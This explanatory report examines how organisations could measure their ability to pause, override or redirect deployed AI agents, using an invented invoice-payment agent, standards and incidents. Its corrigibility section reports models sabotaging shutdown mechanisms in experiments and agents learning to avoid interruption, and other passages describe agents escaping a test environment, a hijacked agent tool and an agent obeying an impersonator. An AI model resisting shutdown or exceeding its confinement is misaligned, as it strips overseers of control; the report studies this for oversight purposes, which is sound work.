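# Measuring whether organisations can pause, override or redirect deployed AI systems

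## What a deployed AI system consists of and who controls its parts

An organisation deploys an AI system when it puts the system to work, whether to answer customers, write software or pay bills. Laws, technical standards and company policies commonly rest on the assumption that somebody can halt or correct such a system while it runs. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Whether a given organisation can do so is hard to establish, because a modern AI system usually has several parts run by different firms, and each firm can switch off only its own. Any measurement therefore has to start by identifying the parts and who controls them.

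### A payment agent and its parts

In this invented example, a furniture wholesaler receives about 6,000 supplier invoices a month and uses an agent to handle them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools with limited supervision. This one opens each emailed invoice, compares it with the order in the accounting system and instructs the bank to pay. Invoices above €10,000 wait for a clerk, and the agent pays the rest unaided. The wholesaler rents access to the underlying model from the AI company that built it, and runs its own part of the software on a cloud company's machines. At 9.00 one Monday, the agent starts paying some invoices twice and sending other payments to account numbers that appear in an email but not in the wholesaler's register of suppliers. At 10.40 a supplier telephones to ask why the same sum has arrived twice. By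 then the agent has sent 41 payments, and nobody knows how many are wrong, or why.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar case. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. It gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record every action under a trusted agent's name.

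The model is the part that most people mean by "the AI". It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed and which a computer uses to turn input text into output text. Given an invoice and some instructions, the wholesaler's model may produce a request to pay a supplier €4,150, but it does not make the payment. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. If someone asks a model to send an email, for example, the model produces a request, and the program that holds the mail account must then send the email. The model runs on servers with specialised processors, which in this case also serve many other customers.

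The agent program is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop. It sends the model the wholesaler's instructions, the new invoice, its notes from earlier steps and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request, adds the result to its notes and calls the model again, until it has dealt with the invoice. Engineers often call this software a harness, while the American standards agency NIST calls it scaffolding. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

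Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the core of such a program takes about 20 to 30 lines of code, and that a program that loses its connection to one company's model can switch to another's. Working deployments are larger. Perez uses "the program" to mean the software that drives the model, the connectors through which it reaches its tools, and the services those connectors lead to. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, so what a company lists as one agent may be a dozen running processes.

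Tools are the functions that the program can carry out at the model's request. The wholesaler's agent has four: it can read the mailbox, extract text from a PDF, look up and change entries in the accounting system, and send a payment order to the bank. Most tools need credentials, which are passwords and digital keys that prove to another system that the caller has permission. The Australian Signals Directorate advises giving every agent its own identity and keys, partly because a thief can do more with a key that several agents share. The wholesaler's agent instead shares a key with the payroll program, the only one the bank issued to the wholesaler for payment orders, so cancelling it to stop the agent would also stop the wages.

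The agent's tools act on outside systems, such as the bank, the suppliers' accounts and other people's mailboxes. NIST's inquiry covers only agents that can make persistent changes outside the agent system, which it calls changes to "external state". Sending a payment order is one example. A Gulf News commentary on a similar workflow points out that stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent.

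### Who controls what

The wholesaler is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. The AI company is the developer, which trained the model and runs the servers that answer requests to it. The cloud operator rents out the computer that the agent program runs on. Control typically divides roughly as follows.

| Part | In the payment case | Who normally controls it |
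|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns an invoice and instructions into a request to pay | Developer |
| Model's servers | Answer the wholesaler's requests and those of other customers | Developer, or a cloud operator that hosts the model |
| Agent program | Calls the model, keeps notes, carries out requests | Deployer, or the vendor that sold it the agent |
| Program's server | Rented machine on which the program runs | Deployer, through its account; the cloud operator can also shut it down |
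| Tools | Mailbox, PDF reader, accounting system, payment orders | Deployer; outside suppliers for some tools |
| Credentials | Passwords and the bank's key | Deployer; the issuer (here the bank) can cancel them |
| Outside systems | Bank, suppliers' accounts | Their owners |

Perez divides the system in much the same way but adds two layers underneath, the processors and the power supply, which add chip makers, regulators, utilities and data centres to the list. He notes that the model and the program usually run on different firms' servers, and that more than two firms may be involved. If the wholesaler had bought a finished agent instead of assembling its own, a software vendor would stand between it and the model's provider, which is a common arrangement. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) and found that nearly all of them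 rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Many companies that sell agents therefore do not control the model inside them. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's own head of IT would be the one to shut off AI that comes embedded in business software.

Knowledge of the system is divided along with control. On that Monday, the wholesaler knows that payments are going wrong but cannot look inside the model. The developer can, but it sees only text from one customer among many and does not know which invoices are genuine. The cloud operator sees a machine that appears to be working normally. Perez contrasts this with aviation, where an airline does not build its aircraft but has its own engineers and flight data, so it can press the manufacturer with some independence. Deployers of AI often notice trouble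 first, yet they depend on the developer's account of the model. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that tools may act outside the part of the system that anyone is monitoring. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, conclude that no single actor can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure. If that is right, a score given to the wholesaler alone will partly reflect how its suppliers perform.

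### Hosted and downloadable models

The table assumes a hosted model, meaning that the weights stay on servers the developer controls and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can block one account, substitute another version or withdraw the model from everyone, but it may be unable to block a particular group of users. In June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company withdrew both from everyone because it found that it could not sort its users by nationality.

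Other developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot switch off these copies, and nobody can recall them. People who hold a copy can also retrain it or remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks.

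A downloadable model would give the wholesaler control over more of the system, because it could run the model on a server in its own building and shut it down without asking anyone. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre seems to value this. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the centre grades restrictions on an agent's network access in four levels, and the highest is a locally hosted model with no outside connection. But a developer or government would find it harder to halt a downloadable model everywhere. Shutting down AI systems is fairly straightforward while they remain in data centres, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), and much harder once copies have spread to personal computers. A claim that "the model can be stopped" is therefore of little use unless it specifies whether it refers to one deployment or all copies.

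### Internal use by the developer

Developers also use their own models, often before customers can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively within the developing organization", and distinguishes it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet used for real work. Internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Some companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Employees may be able to rewrite a system's standing instructions, and the system may have permission to change the company's code, start training runs or call other AI systems.

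When a company uses an AI system internally, it is both developer and deployer, so it has fewer outsiders to contact when something goes wrong. But there are also no customers to complain and no outside researchers testing the product. Kwon and Casper observe that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it, and their own examples rely heavily on chief executives' public remarks. It is also unclear where one system ends and another begins when an agent can modify the code that other agents depend on. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European law covers internal use at all.

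When measuring intervention, internal use counts as deployment if the system can act on real systems. Under NIST's test of external state, which suits this purpose, a model that can merge code into the company's products counts as deployed even if no customer ever uses it, while one that only drafts summaries for researchers does not. The test has to be based on what a system can reach, whatever its operators intended. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

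### Why the question became pressing in 2026

By then, companies had given agents substantial work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a sharp increase in deployed agents during 2025, with rising autonomy, that continued into 2026. An agent can complete a mistaken payment itself, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until a reader acts on it. The July break-in was also one of several incidents. On 20 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice ahead of its formal guidance, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* links the advice to a series of cases in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Politicians spoke of a "kill switch", and members of both houses of the US Congress proposed bills that would make shutdown mechanisms mandatory. Gulf News reports that California's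 governor asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs and on independent checks that they work. Those checks would require something that can be measured.

### Measuring a policy, a mechanism or a result

A governance metric is a number or grade that describes how well an organisation controls something, in a form that a board, auditor or regulator can compare over time or between organisations. A metric for the ability to stop an AI system can measure a policy, a mechanism or a result, and the same company may score very differently on each. Suppose a wholesaler's manual says that the finance director may suspend its AI payment agent at any time. A policy metric records whether this rule exists. A mechanism metric records whether a working control supports the rule, such as a command that pauses the agent program. A result metric counts the wrong payments that went out after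 the director gave the order. If the director was on a flight when the agent started making wrong payments, the wholesaler could score well on policy and mechanism but still lose the money.

Existing documents mix these up. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which Perez examines, requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back and turn features off, including how long each step takes to reach every endpoint. This is a requirement for documentation, though an unusually specific one, and Perez points out that it assumes a capability the standard never requires anyone to build. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework comes closer to a mechanism measure because it calls for means of disengaging or deactivating a system to be "in place and applied", but an organisation could satisfy that wording without ever having timed a stop.

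Measures of results are scarcer. In a rare large-scale attempt, Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he retained, nobody stopped the system. This figure should not be read as a failure rate for stop mechanisms, because it includes cases in which no stop was feasible. Successful stops are also probably under-represented, since a stop that comes in time leaves little harm to report. And because the figure describes incidents rather than organisations, it cannot show whether a company with no entry in the database has excellent controls or has simply not needed them yet.

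## Defining intervention capability and telling it apart from related ideas

If an auditor asked whether a furniture wholesaler could stop its AI payment agent, the finance director would probably say yes. That could mean that the director knows whom to call, that the software has a pause command, or that someone has used the command and it worked. Another company might mean something different by yes, so an auditor comparing the two would need to ask a more precise question.

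### Building the definition

A claim that a system can be stopped is ambiguous unless it names the system (S) and the organisation (O) that can stop it. For example, "The agent can be stopped" is true if the developer can block the wholesaler's account, even if the wholesaler's staff can only telephone the developer.

The claim also has to specify the intervention (a). Pausing a system means stopping all or part of it so that it can later be restarted or taken out of service. Overriding it means replacing or cancelling a particular output, decision or action while the system keeps running. Redirecting it means changing its instructions, permissions, routing or version so that it behaves differently from then on. The wholesaler may do one of these well and another badly. It can pause the agent program with a single command, but once a payment order has reached the bank, cancelling it depends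 on the bank.

Scope (s) is the set of processes, copies, tools or users that the intervention has to reach. If the agent runs as a dozen processes and the pause command reaches ten, the other two keep making payments. An organisation that can stop everything may still be unable to stop only a part. Perez recounts that when the US Commerce Department issued an order to Anthropic in June 2026, Anthropic could withdraw the two models from everyone but not from foreign nationals alone, so it had the capability only at the wider scope.

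Time (t) runs from the start of the fault until someone has confirmed that its effects have ended. In the payment case, the supplier called 100 minutes after the first bad payment, so the intervention time is more than 100 minutes even if the pause command works in two seconds. Without a time limit in the definition, a company that would have stopped the agent on Thursday would count as having the same capability as one that would have stopped it before the second payment.

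The intervention may itself do harm, and h is the most harm it is allowed to do. For example, cancelling the wholesaler's shared bank key would stop wage payments as well as the agent. Without this limit, cutting the power to the whole building would be rated an excellent intervention, regardless of the harm it caused.

The conditions (c) are the circumstances in which the claim should hold, such as the hour, who is absent and which other systems are down. The probability (p) is the share of occasions on which the intervention succeeds under those conditions. One successful stop shows only that p is above zero. The probability has to hold for each listed condition separately, because a company that succeeds on 95% of all occasions might still fail every time at weekends if only 5% of faults happen then.

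These terms together give a working definition, which does not come from any law or standard: organisation O can perform intervention a on system S, over scope s and under conditions c, within time t, with probability at least p, and at a cost no greater than h. If T is the time that the intervention takes to cover the whole of s, and H is the harm that it causes, then O has the capability when

Pr(T ≤ t and H ≤ h | c) ≥ p

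for each condition in c. A complete claim by the wholesaler might be that it can pause all twelve processes of its payment agent within 15 minutes of the first wrong payment, at any hour and with the finance director out of reach, on at least 95 occasions in 100, without delaying wages.

An organisation that meets this test also meets every easier version of it, meaning one that allows more time or a higher cost, or requires a lower probability. Two organisations may still have no clear ranking, because one can be faster and the other more reliable. A fair comparison would hold every term but one constant, for example by measuring how long each organisation needs at the same scope, conditions, probability and cost.

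The definition leaves out how often an organisation stops a system that was working properly. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) faced this problem when building a benchmark for text signals placed on web pages and meant to halt misbehaving agents. A signal that halted every agent would score perfectly but also shut down legitimate automation, so they also tested each signal on harmless tasks. An organisation's record similarly needs a separate count of false stops.

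### Controllability and the four dimensions of a stop

The closest published concept is probably controllability, which two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, set out in a technical specification numbered TS 8200. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes it as the property of an AI system that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The controller is an authorised human or another external agent. A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

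- It can represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and so pass from one state to another.

Several of the specification's terms resemble those in the working definition. The "cost of control" covers an intervention's side effects and the resources it uses, including time, so it is broader than h. A "control point" is a place where someone can apply a control, such as a software function or a physical switch, and the "span of control" is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. This is related to scope, but scope covers what those control points have to reach.

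The main difference is that controllability is a property of the AI system and intervention capability is a property of an organisation. ISO/IEC state that they do not presuppose who or what does the controlling. The wholesaler's agent could have met both conditions on that Monday morning, since it kept logs and would have paused on command, even though nobody was reading the logs. The two conditions also include no deadline or probability, although ISO/IEC add in the introduction that a transfer of control should ideally happen within reasonable time limits, and that testing can establish whether control is effective.

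ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. It seems to be a prerequisite of intervention capability too, since even a power switch can be a control point. But an organisation can own a controllable system and still be unable to stop it in time.

Perez approaches the matter from law and divides a stop into four dimensions:

- **Technical affordances:** what it is possible to interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what risk of collateral harm.
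- **Interruption authority:** who may stop what, under which conditions and against whose objection.
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop.

He applies these to the June order. Anthropic had the technical affordance, since it could cut off access, but the other three were in dispute. It was unclear whether the company, the government or both should have the authority to stop such a service. The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. They also disagreed about who should make the final decision on whether the model was safe.

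The working definition covers most of the technical affordances through a, s, t and h, but it has no separate terms for authority, triggers or standing. These should still affect the result, because a company where nobody knows who may decide, or what evidence is enough, will take longer to act and will fail more often. An investigator would need something like Perez's questions to find out which of them caused a poor result. His dimensions also address whether a stop was justified, which cannot be determined by measuring speed or reliability.

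### Authority, approval, containment and reporting

An organisation may be unable to stop a system even if it has legal authority over the system, requires human approval, contains the system and reports every incident.

Legal authority is permission to stop a system. In June the Commerce Department could issue an order, but only Anthropic could carry it out. An engineer can also have the right password but no permission to use it. Perez found both gaps in his study of AI incidents. Authority was more often missing for harms such as deepfakes and fraud, while technical means were more often missing for vehicles and robots.

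Human approval comes before an action. The clerk who checks invoices above €10,000 can prevent a large wrong payment but does not stop the smaller ones that the agent is already sending. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks, recommends narrow permissions and human approval for systems with too much autonomy. Perez points out that neither remedy halts a system that is already running. An intervention also doesn't have to involve a human. Certified flight-control systems, for example, can already take over from the crew. If the wholesaler's agent program suspended itself after its first payment to an unregistered account, the intervention time would probably be much shorter than any clerk could achieve.

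Containment limits what a system can reach, for example by cutting a test environment off from the internet. It can make an intervention less urgent, but it can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Being able to end the effects on its own machines did not mean Hugging Face could pause the agents.

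Companies report incidents after they happen, so a company could report every one by the legal deadline without having stopped any of them. Its reports may contain evidence about how long interventions took, but they will tend to leave out faults that someone caught early.

### Corrigibility

Researchers in AI safety have studied off switches for more than a decade, largely under the name of corrigibility. Lee and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper by Soares and others, define corrigibility as an AI's disposition to allow external correction. The concern is that a capable system may have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running.

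Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game, in which a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 if the human knows which case is true, because the human will allow the good plan and block the bad one. The machine therefore does best by waiting and leaving the off switch alone.

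This incentive disappears if the machine is certain that its plan is good. It also weakens as the human's judgement gets worse. In this example, the machine does better to act at once if the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. According to Perez, Stuart Russell, who co-created the game, later argued that only a machine that remains uncertain about its objective will reliably let people switch it off.

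Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on safely interruptible agents deals with systems that learn by trial and reward. Such a system also learns from repeated interruptions, and it may learn to avoid them, perhaps by disabling the stop button, or to seek them out. Perez summarises their result as showing that only some learning algorithms can escape this problem. He also describes three later theorems by Elliott Thornley, in which agents that satisfy fairly modest conditions of rational choice often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen the incentive to interfere with the button.

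Working models have since resisted shutdown in experiments. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Perez cautions that these situations are stylised and that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%.

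All this concerns the model, which can act only through the agent program. The wholesaler can stop that program by ordinary means, such as closing an account, however the model is disposed to behave.

An obedient model also gives an organisation little protection if nobody orders a stop, or if the wrong person does. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges, and the agent complied. The agent accepted correction, but its owner did not have secure control of it.

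Corrigibility affects how likely a stop is to succeed when it depends on the model's cooperation. Lee and colleagues distinguish between a stop signal that never reaches the agent and one that the agent reads but ignores. Their benchmark guarantees delivery in order to measure compliance alone, so they treat their results as an upper bound on how well a signal would work in practice. If a signal reached an agent 80% of the time and the agent complied with 90% of the signals it received, the chance of a stop would be 72%. The overall chance would be lower if people sometimes failed to notice the fault.

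### Four hard cases

Even on an escalator, where the hazard is visible and anyone may press the stop button, intervention can be slow. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck. More than a dozen people walked past, according to Braddish, in *Escalator accident*, and an employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) took more than 20 minutes to arrive and stop the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later.

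Accounts differ on when anyone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that a passer-by called emergency services after roughly 18 minutes, which brought MBTA staff to the scene. But according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), nobody had called them yet when the employee stopped the escalator at 5.21. The inspector on duty had started work at 4.45 and was completing the tasks for opening the station.

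The escalator appears to have been controllable throughout in the ISO/IEC sense, and a technician testing the button that morning would presumably have recorded a stop within seconds. But the intervention came more than 20 minutes after the fall, which was too late. The MBTA stresses that any member of the public can press the button, and the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach. This leaves much of the detection and decision to strangers.

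If the MBTA relies on passers-by to stop its escalators, a measure of its ability to stop them should include passers-by, even if they are not part of the organisation. Their willingness to act affects the probability that a stop will happen, so a measure that excluded them would not describe the arrangement in use.

Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that on 31 July a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator, and this time a fellow rider pressed the stop button. She injured her hand and, according to Axios (2026), went to hospital. The button was available on both occasions, so both incidents would get the same score on a measure of the mechanism alone. Two incidents are far too few to estimate p.

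When the developer can stop a system but the deployer cannot, each organisation needs its own figure for how long stopping it takes. Suppose the wholesaler had bought its agent as an online service that only the supplier could pause. The supplier might need five minutes, but the wholesaler would first have to find the emergency number, convince a support engineer that the payments were wrong and wait for a decision. The wholesaler could still have the capability if the supplier had agreed to act on such requests and reliably did so. Otherwise it could only ask for a pause. Using the supplier's five minutes as the wholesaler's figure would leave out most of the delay.

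When a model's weights can be downloaded, results also differ between organisations. A deployer may score very well for the copy on its own server. For the developer, if the scope is every copy in the world, p is close to zero however much time it has and however good its emergency procedures are, because p measures what the developer can still do after publishing the weights. Anyone who thinks an index should not penalise open publication can choose a narrower scope, provided they state it.

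In other cases, stopping a system does more harm than letting it run. Perez gives the example of a process plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects others across the network. Similarly, switching off an AI ambulance dispatcher on a busy night might leave callers waiting, which could do more harm than a few poor dispatching decisions. The operator might have a reliable switch and still be unable to pause the system without causing unacceptable harm. It would need a way to override individual decisions, or human dispatchers ready to take over.

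ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and they count uncertain states as unsafe. By that standard, the ambulance system would not be in a safe state after a shutdown until somebody confirmed who was dispatching the ambulances.

This case also shows that h has to vary with the fault. A fixed ceiling of €50,000 is too high for a fault that would cost €5,000 and much too low for one that could kill someone. Somebody must therefore estimate the harm of letting the system run, which may be the hardest thing to know during an incident.

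### Should the definition require real conditions?

The escalator example is a good reason to include real conditions in the definition. A technician who knows where the button is and plans to press it has a much easier task than a commuter who comes upon an accident before dawn. Another reason is that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires action, according to research Perez cites. Someone waiting to stop an AI system is usually in that position.

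The fault that makes it necessary to stop a system may also disable the means of stopping it. ISO/IEC describe an "out of control state" in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, and list interrupted communications, limited resources and security problems among the causes. An attacker who has taken over the wholesaler's agent may also have taken over the account that pauses it. Tests under ideal conditions would miss these problems and so tend to overstate the probability of success.

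The objection is that nobody can observe real conditions before a crisis. If only real emergencies count, nobody can measure the capability of an organisation that has never had one, and a single emergency provides only one observation. Managers could also explain away any failure that follows a successful drill by saying the conditions were different.

This objection to the phrase "under real conditions" is strong when nobody specifies the conditions, but much weaker when they are listed. The MBTA could use a dummy to test how quickly its staff would find a trapped passenger at five in the morning, while the inspector was busy opening the station. The wholesaler could send a test payment on a Saturday night while the finance director was on a flight. Either organisation could then find out that its claim was false before anyone was harmed. The number of drills needed to support a figure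 for p is a statistical question.

Some conditions will remain untested because nobody thought of them or because recreating them would be unethical. A figure for p therefore needs to come with a list of the conditions it covers, and it provides little information about any others. AI models often identify a situation as a possible test, so it may be hard to guarantee that a model will not recognise a drill.

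## Pausing a system: where it can be halted and what keeps running

An organisation that wants to pause an AI agent has to decide where to halt it. The parts of the wholesaler's payment agent run in different places, so a halt in one place can leave work running in another. Perez lists six places to halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the processors inside those servers, and the power supply.

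### The six sites

If the developer halts the model, the model stops producing output, so the agent program receives no new payment requests. The program may still carry out requests it received just before the halt. The developer can usually halt one model while its others keep running.

The deployer controls the interfaces to tools. The wholesaler could disable the function that sends payment orders and still let the agent read invoices. This is the halting point closest to the harm, but Perez notes that when one tool is blocked, a program may retry, pick another tool or route the task through a different channel. For example, if the wholesaler's accounting system has its own nightly payment run, the agent could mark an invoice as approved there and the system would pay it that night.

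The deployer or the cloud operator can halt the agent program by shutting down the server that runs it. The model stays available to everyone else, and the program can start again on another machine. Cloud services often restart failed programs automatically, which helps after a crash but can undo a deliberate halt.

Whether the developer halts the model or stops its servers from answering, the wholesaler's agent program gets an error instead of a reply. The program keeps running, as do any tool calls it has already issued. The two halts differ mainly in who else they affect, because the same servers may run several models and serve many customers.

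A deployer can get a similar result without the developer's help by cutting the connection between its agent program and the model. Following the advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in August 2026 would make this easier. The centre wants organisations to keep an emergency shutdown capability so that they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the centre also advises them to separate the agent program, the supporting infrastructure and the model's servers where possible, and to block network connections by default, with a list of permitted exceptions. An organisation that has done this could cut an agent off from its model by deleting one entry from the list. Without default blocking, a program that loses one company's model may switch to another's. Tool calls already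 under way would still go ahead unless the organisation blocked those connections too.

Chip makers and regulators so far have some control over who gets processors, but export controls don't affect processors that are already running. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their licence is periodically renewed. A regulator could then halt a system by refusing to renew the licence, although the system would presumably keep running until the current one expired.

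A utility or data centre can cut the power, which stops everything on the machines that lose it but does not affect systems running elsewhere. Perez warns that this may also destroy or corrupt the logs showing what the agent had been doing.

He does not claim that the six sites are a complete list, and the July break-in at Hugging Face revealed another. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify. Closing that channel would have disrupted their coordination but left every agent running. If one agent had been halted, the others could still have used the messages it had left there.

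### One payment queued, one sent, one settled

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has three payments at different stages when a halt occurs. The model has requested the first, and the agent program has queued it but not yet sent it to the bank. The second has been sent, but the bank has not yet carried it out. The third has settled, and the money is in the recipient's account.

| Site of the halt | Who normally controls it | What happens to the queued payment | What keeps running |
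|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Goes out, unless the program needs another answer from the model first | Agent program and tools |
| Payment tool | Wholesaler | Stays in the queue, unless the program finds another route | Model, agent program, other tools |
| Agent program's server | Wholesaler or cloud operator | Stops for now, but may go out if the program restarts from a saved queue | Model, and any sub-agents on other machines |
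| Model's servers | Developer | Goes out, as when the developer halts the model | Agent program and tools |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Goes out | Everything already running, under present controls |
| Power to the program's server | Utility or data centre | Stops for now, perhaps with the record of it lost | Model, and any sub-agents on other machines |

The sent and settled payments are missing from the table because their results would be the same in every row. The bank carries out the sent payment unless somebody asks it to cancel in time, and the settled payment stays where it is unless the recipient returns it. Perez points out more generally that interrupting an agent at any site does not undo effects it has already produced outside its own environment, even in systems the deployer owns. A wrong entry in the wholesaler's own accounts, for example, would remain after any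 of the six halts.

Based on the table, the wholesaler should probably start with the payment tool, the only site where a halt holds the queued payment without stopping anything else. Blocking the tool inside the agent program also avoids cancelling the bank key that the agent shares with payroll. But no single site deals with all three payments, so the wholesaler would probably also want to halt the program, in case it finds another route, and telephone the bank.

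### What to measure after a halt

Coverage is the share of the running system that a halt reaches. A pause command that reaches ten of an agent's twelve processes has 83% coverage, but this figure can be misleading because the two it misses may be the ones that send payments. Counting only the processes that can change something outside the agent, or reporting them separately, would be more informative.

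The total of twelve also has to be right. Some agents can create sub-agents on their own, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, so a list made when the agent was deployed may soon be out of date. An organisation that stops every process on an incomplete list will report 100% coverage while an agent is still running.

Residual actions are changes to outside systems that take effect after someone orders a halt. Suppose the wholesaler orders one at 10.45, when the agent has sent 43 payments and has 3 more in its queue. Of the 43 sent, 38 have settled and 5 are waiting at the bank. If the developer halts the model and nothing else is done, the 3 queued payments go out and the 5 at the bank settle, which makes 8 residual actions. Blocking the payment tool holds the queue and reduces the number to 5. If the bank then cancels 4 of those, 1 is left.

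The 38 settled payments took effect before the order, so they belong in a separate count of damage to repair, not in the count of residual actions. The count of residual actions should also include their value in euros and how many were wrong, because some of the 8 payments may be correct ones that a supplier is waiting for.

Testers must also check that the system stayed stopped. Ten minutes without activity is weak evidence if the agent normally starts when an invoice arrives and none has arrived. The observation period should include the events that usually start the agent, such as the next invoice, the next scheduled job and the next server restart. The best evidence would come from the bank's record of incoming orders, because a process that the halt missed may not be writing to the log that the wholesaler's staff are watching.

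### Immediate, ordered and standby stops

Factory machines raise a similar problem, since an abrupt stop can damage the machine or injure people nearby. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three categories of stop. Category 0 is "stopping by immediate removal of power", in the wording Perez quotes. Category 1 is a controlled stop followed by the removal of power, and category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on.

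Even an escalator may need more than one kind of stop. In Washington, an ordinary stop brought the steps to rest gradually, within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), so that riders did not pitch forward. An emergency stop is immediate and can injure people if someone presses the button needlessly.

The standard was written for machines, but the categories carry over to software fairly well:

- **Immediate cut (category 0).** The wholesaler kills every process and withdraws the agent's permissions at once. This doesn't require the agent program to cooperate, but it loses track of whatever the program was doing.
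- **Ordered shutdown (category 1).** The program accepts no new invoices, finishes or cancels the current one, writes down the status of every payment and then exits.
- **Standby (category 2).** The program stays loaded, with its notes and connections intact, but takes no action. Staff can examine it and restart it in seconds.

An immediate cut can cause the fault the wholesaler is trying to stop. If the program has sent an order to the bank but has not yet recorded doing so, it may send the order again when it restarts. An ordered shutdown avoids this but depends on the program still following instructions, so it is a poor choice if an attacker has taken over. On standby, the program keeps its permissions, so anything that reactivates it can start the payments again.

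On that Monday morning, the wholesaler has reasons to choose either of the first two categories. The duplicate payments look like an ordinary software fault, which favours an ordered shutdown, but the unfamiliar account numbers look more like manipulation, which favours an immediate cut. The wholesaler could also treat parts of the system differently, cutting off the payment tool immediately and putting the rest of the agent on standby until somebody understands what happened.

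Process plants are commonly designed to move towards a safe condition when they lose power or a control signal. The wholesaler could copy this by making its payment tool accept orders only while a separate monitoring program renews permission every minute. If the monitor crashed or a clerk switched it off, payments would stop without anyone having to reach the agent.

Attackers can also target such a control. Perez describes the Triton malware, which was designed to reprogram the safety controllers that were supposed to bring a Saudi petrochemical plant to a safe state. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

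### A safe state for each system

The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but it does not define a safe state. ISO/IEC defines one generally, as a state without unwanted consequences or loss of control, but the wholesaler's staff cannot work out from that what to check. Perez argues that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which sites people stopped and what they preserved at each step.

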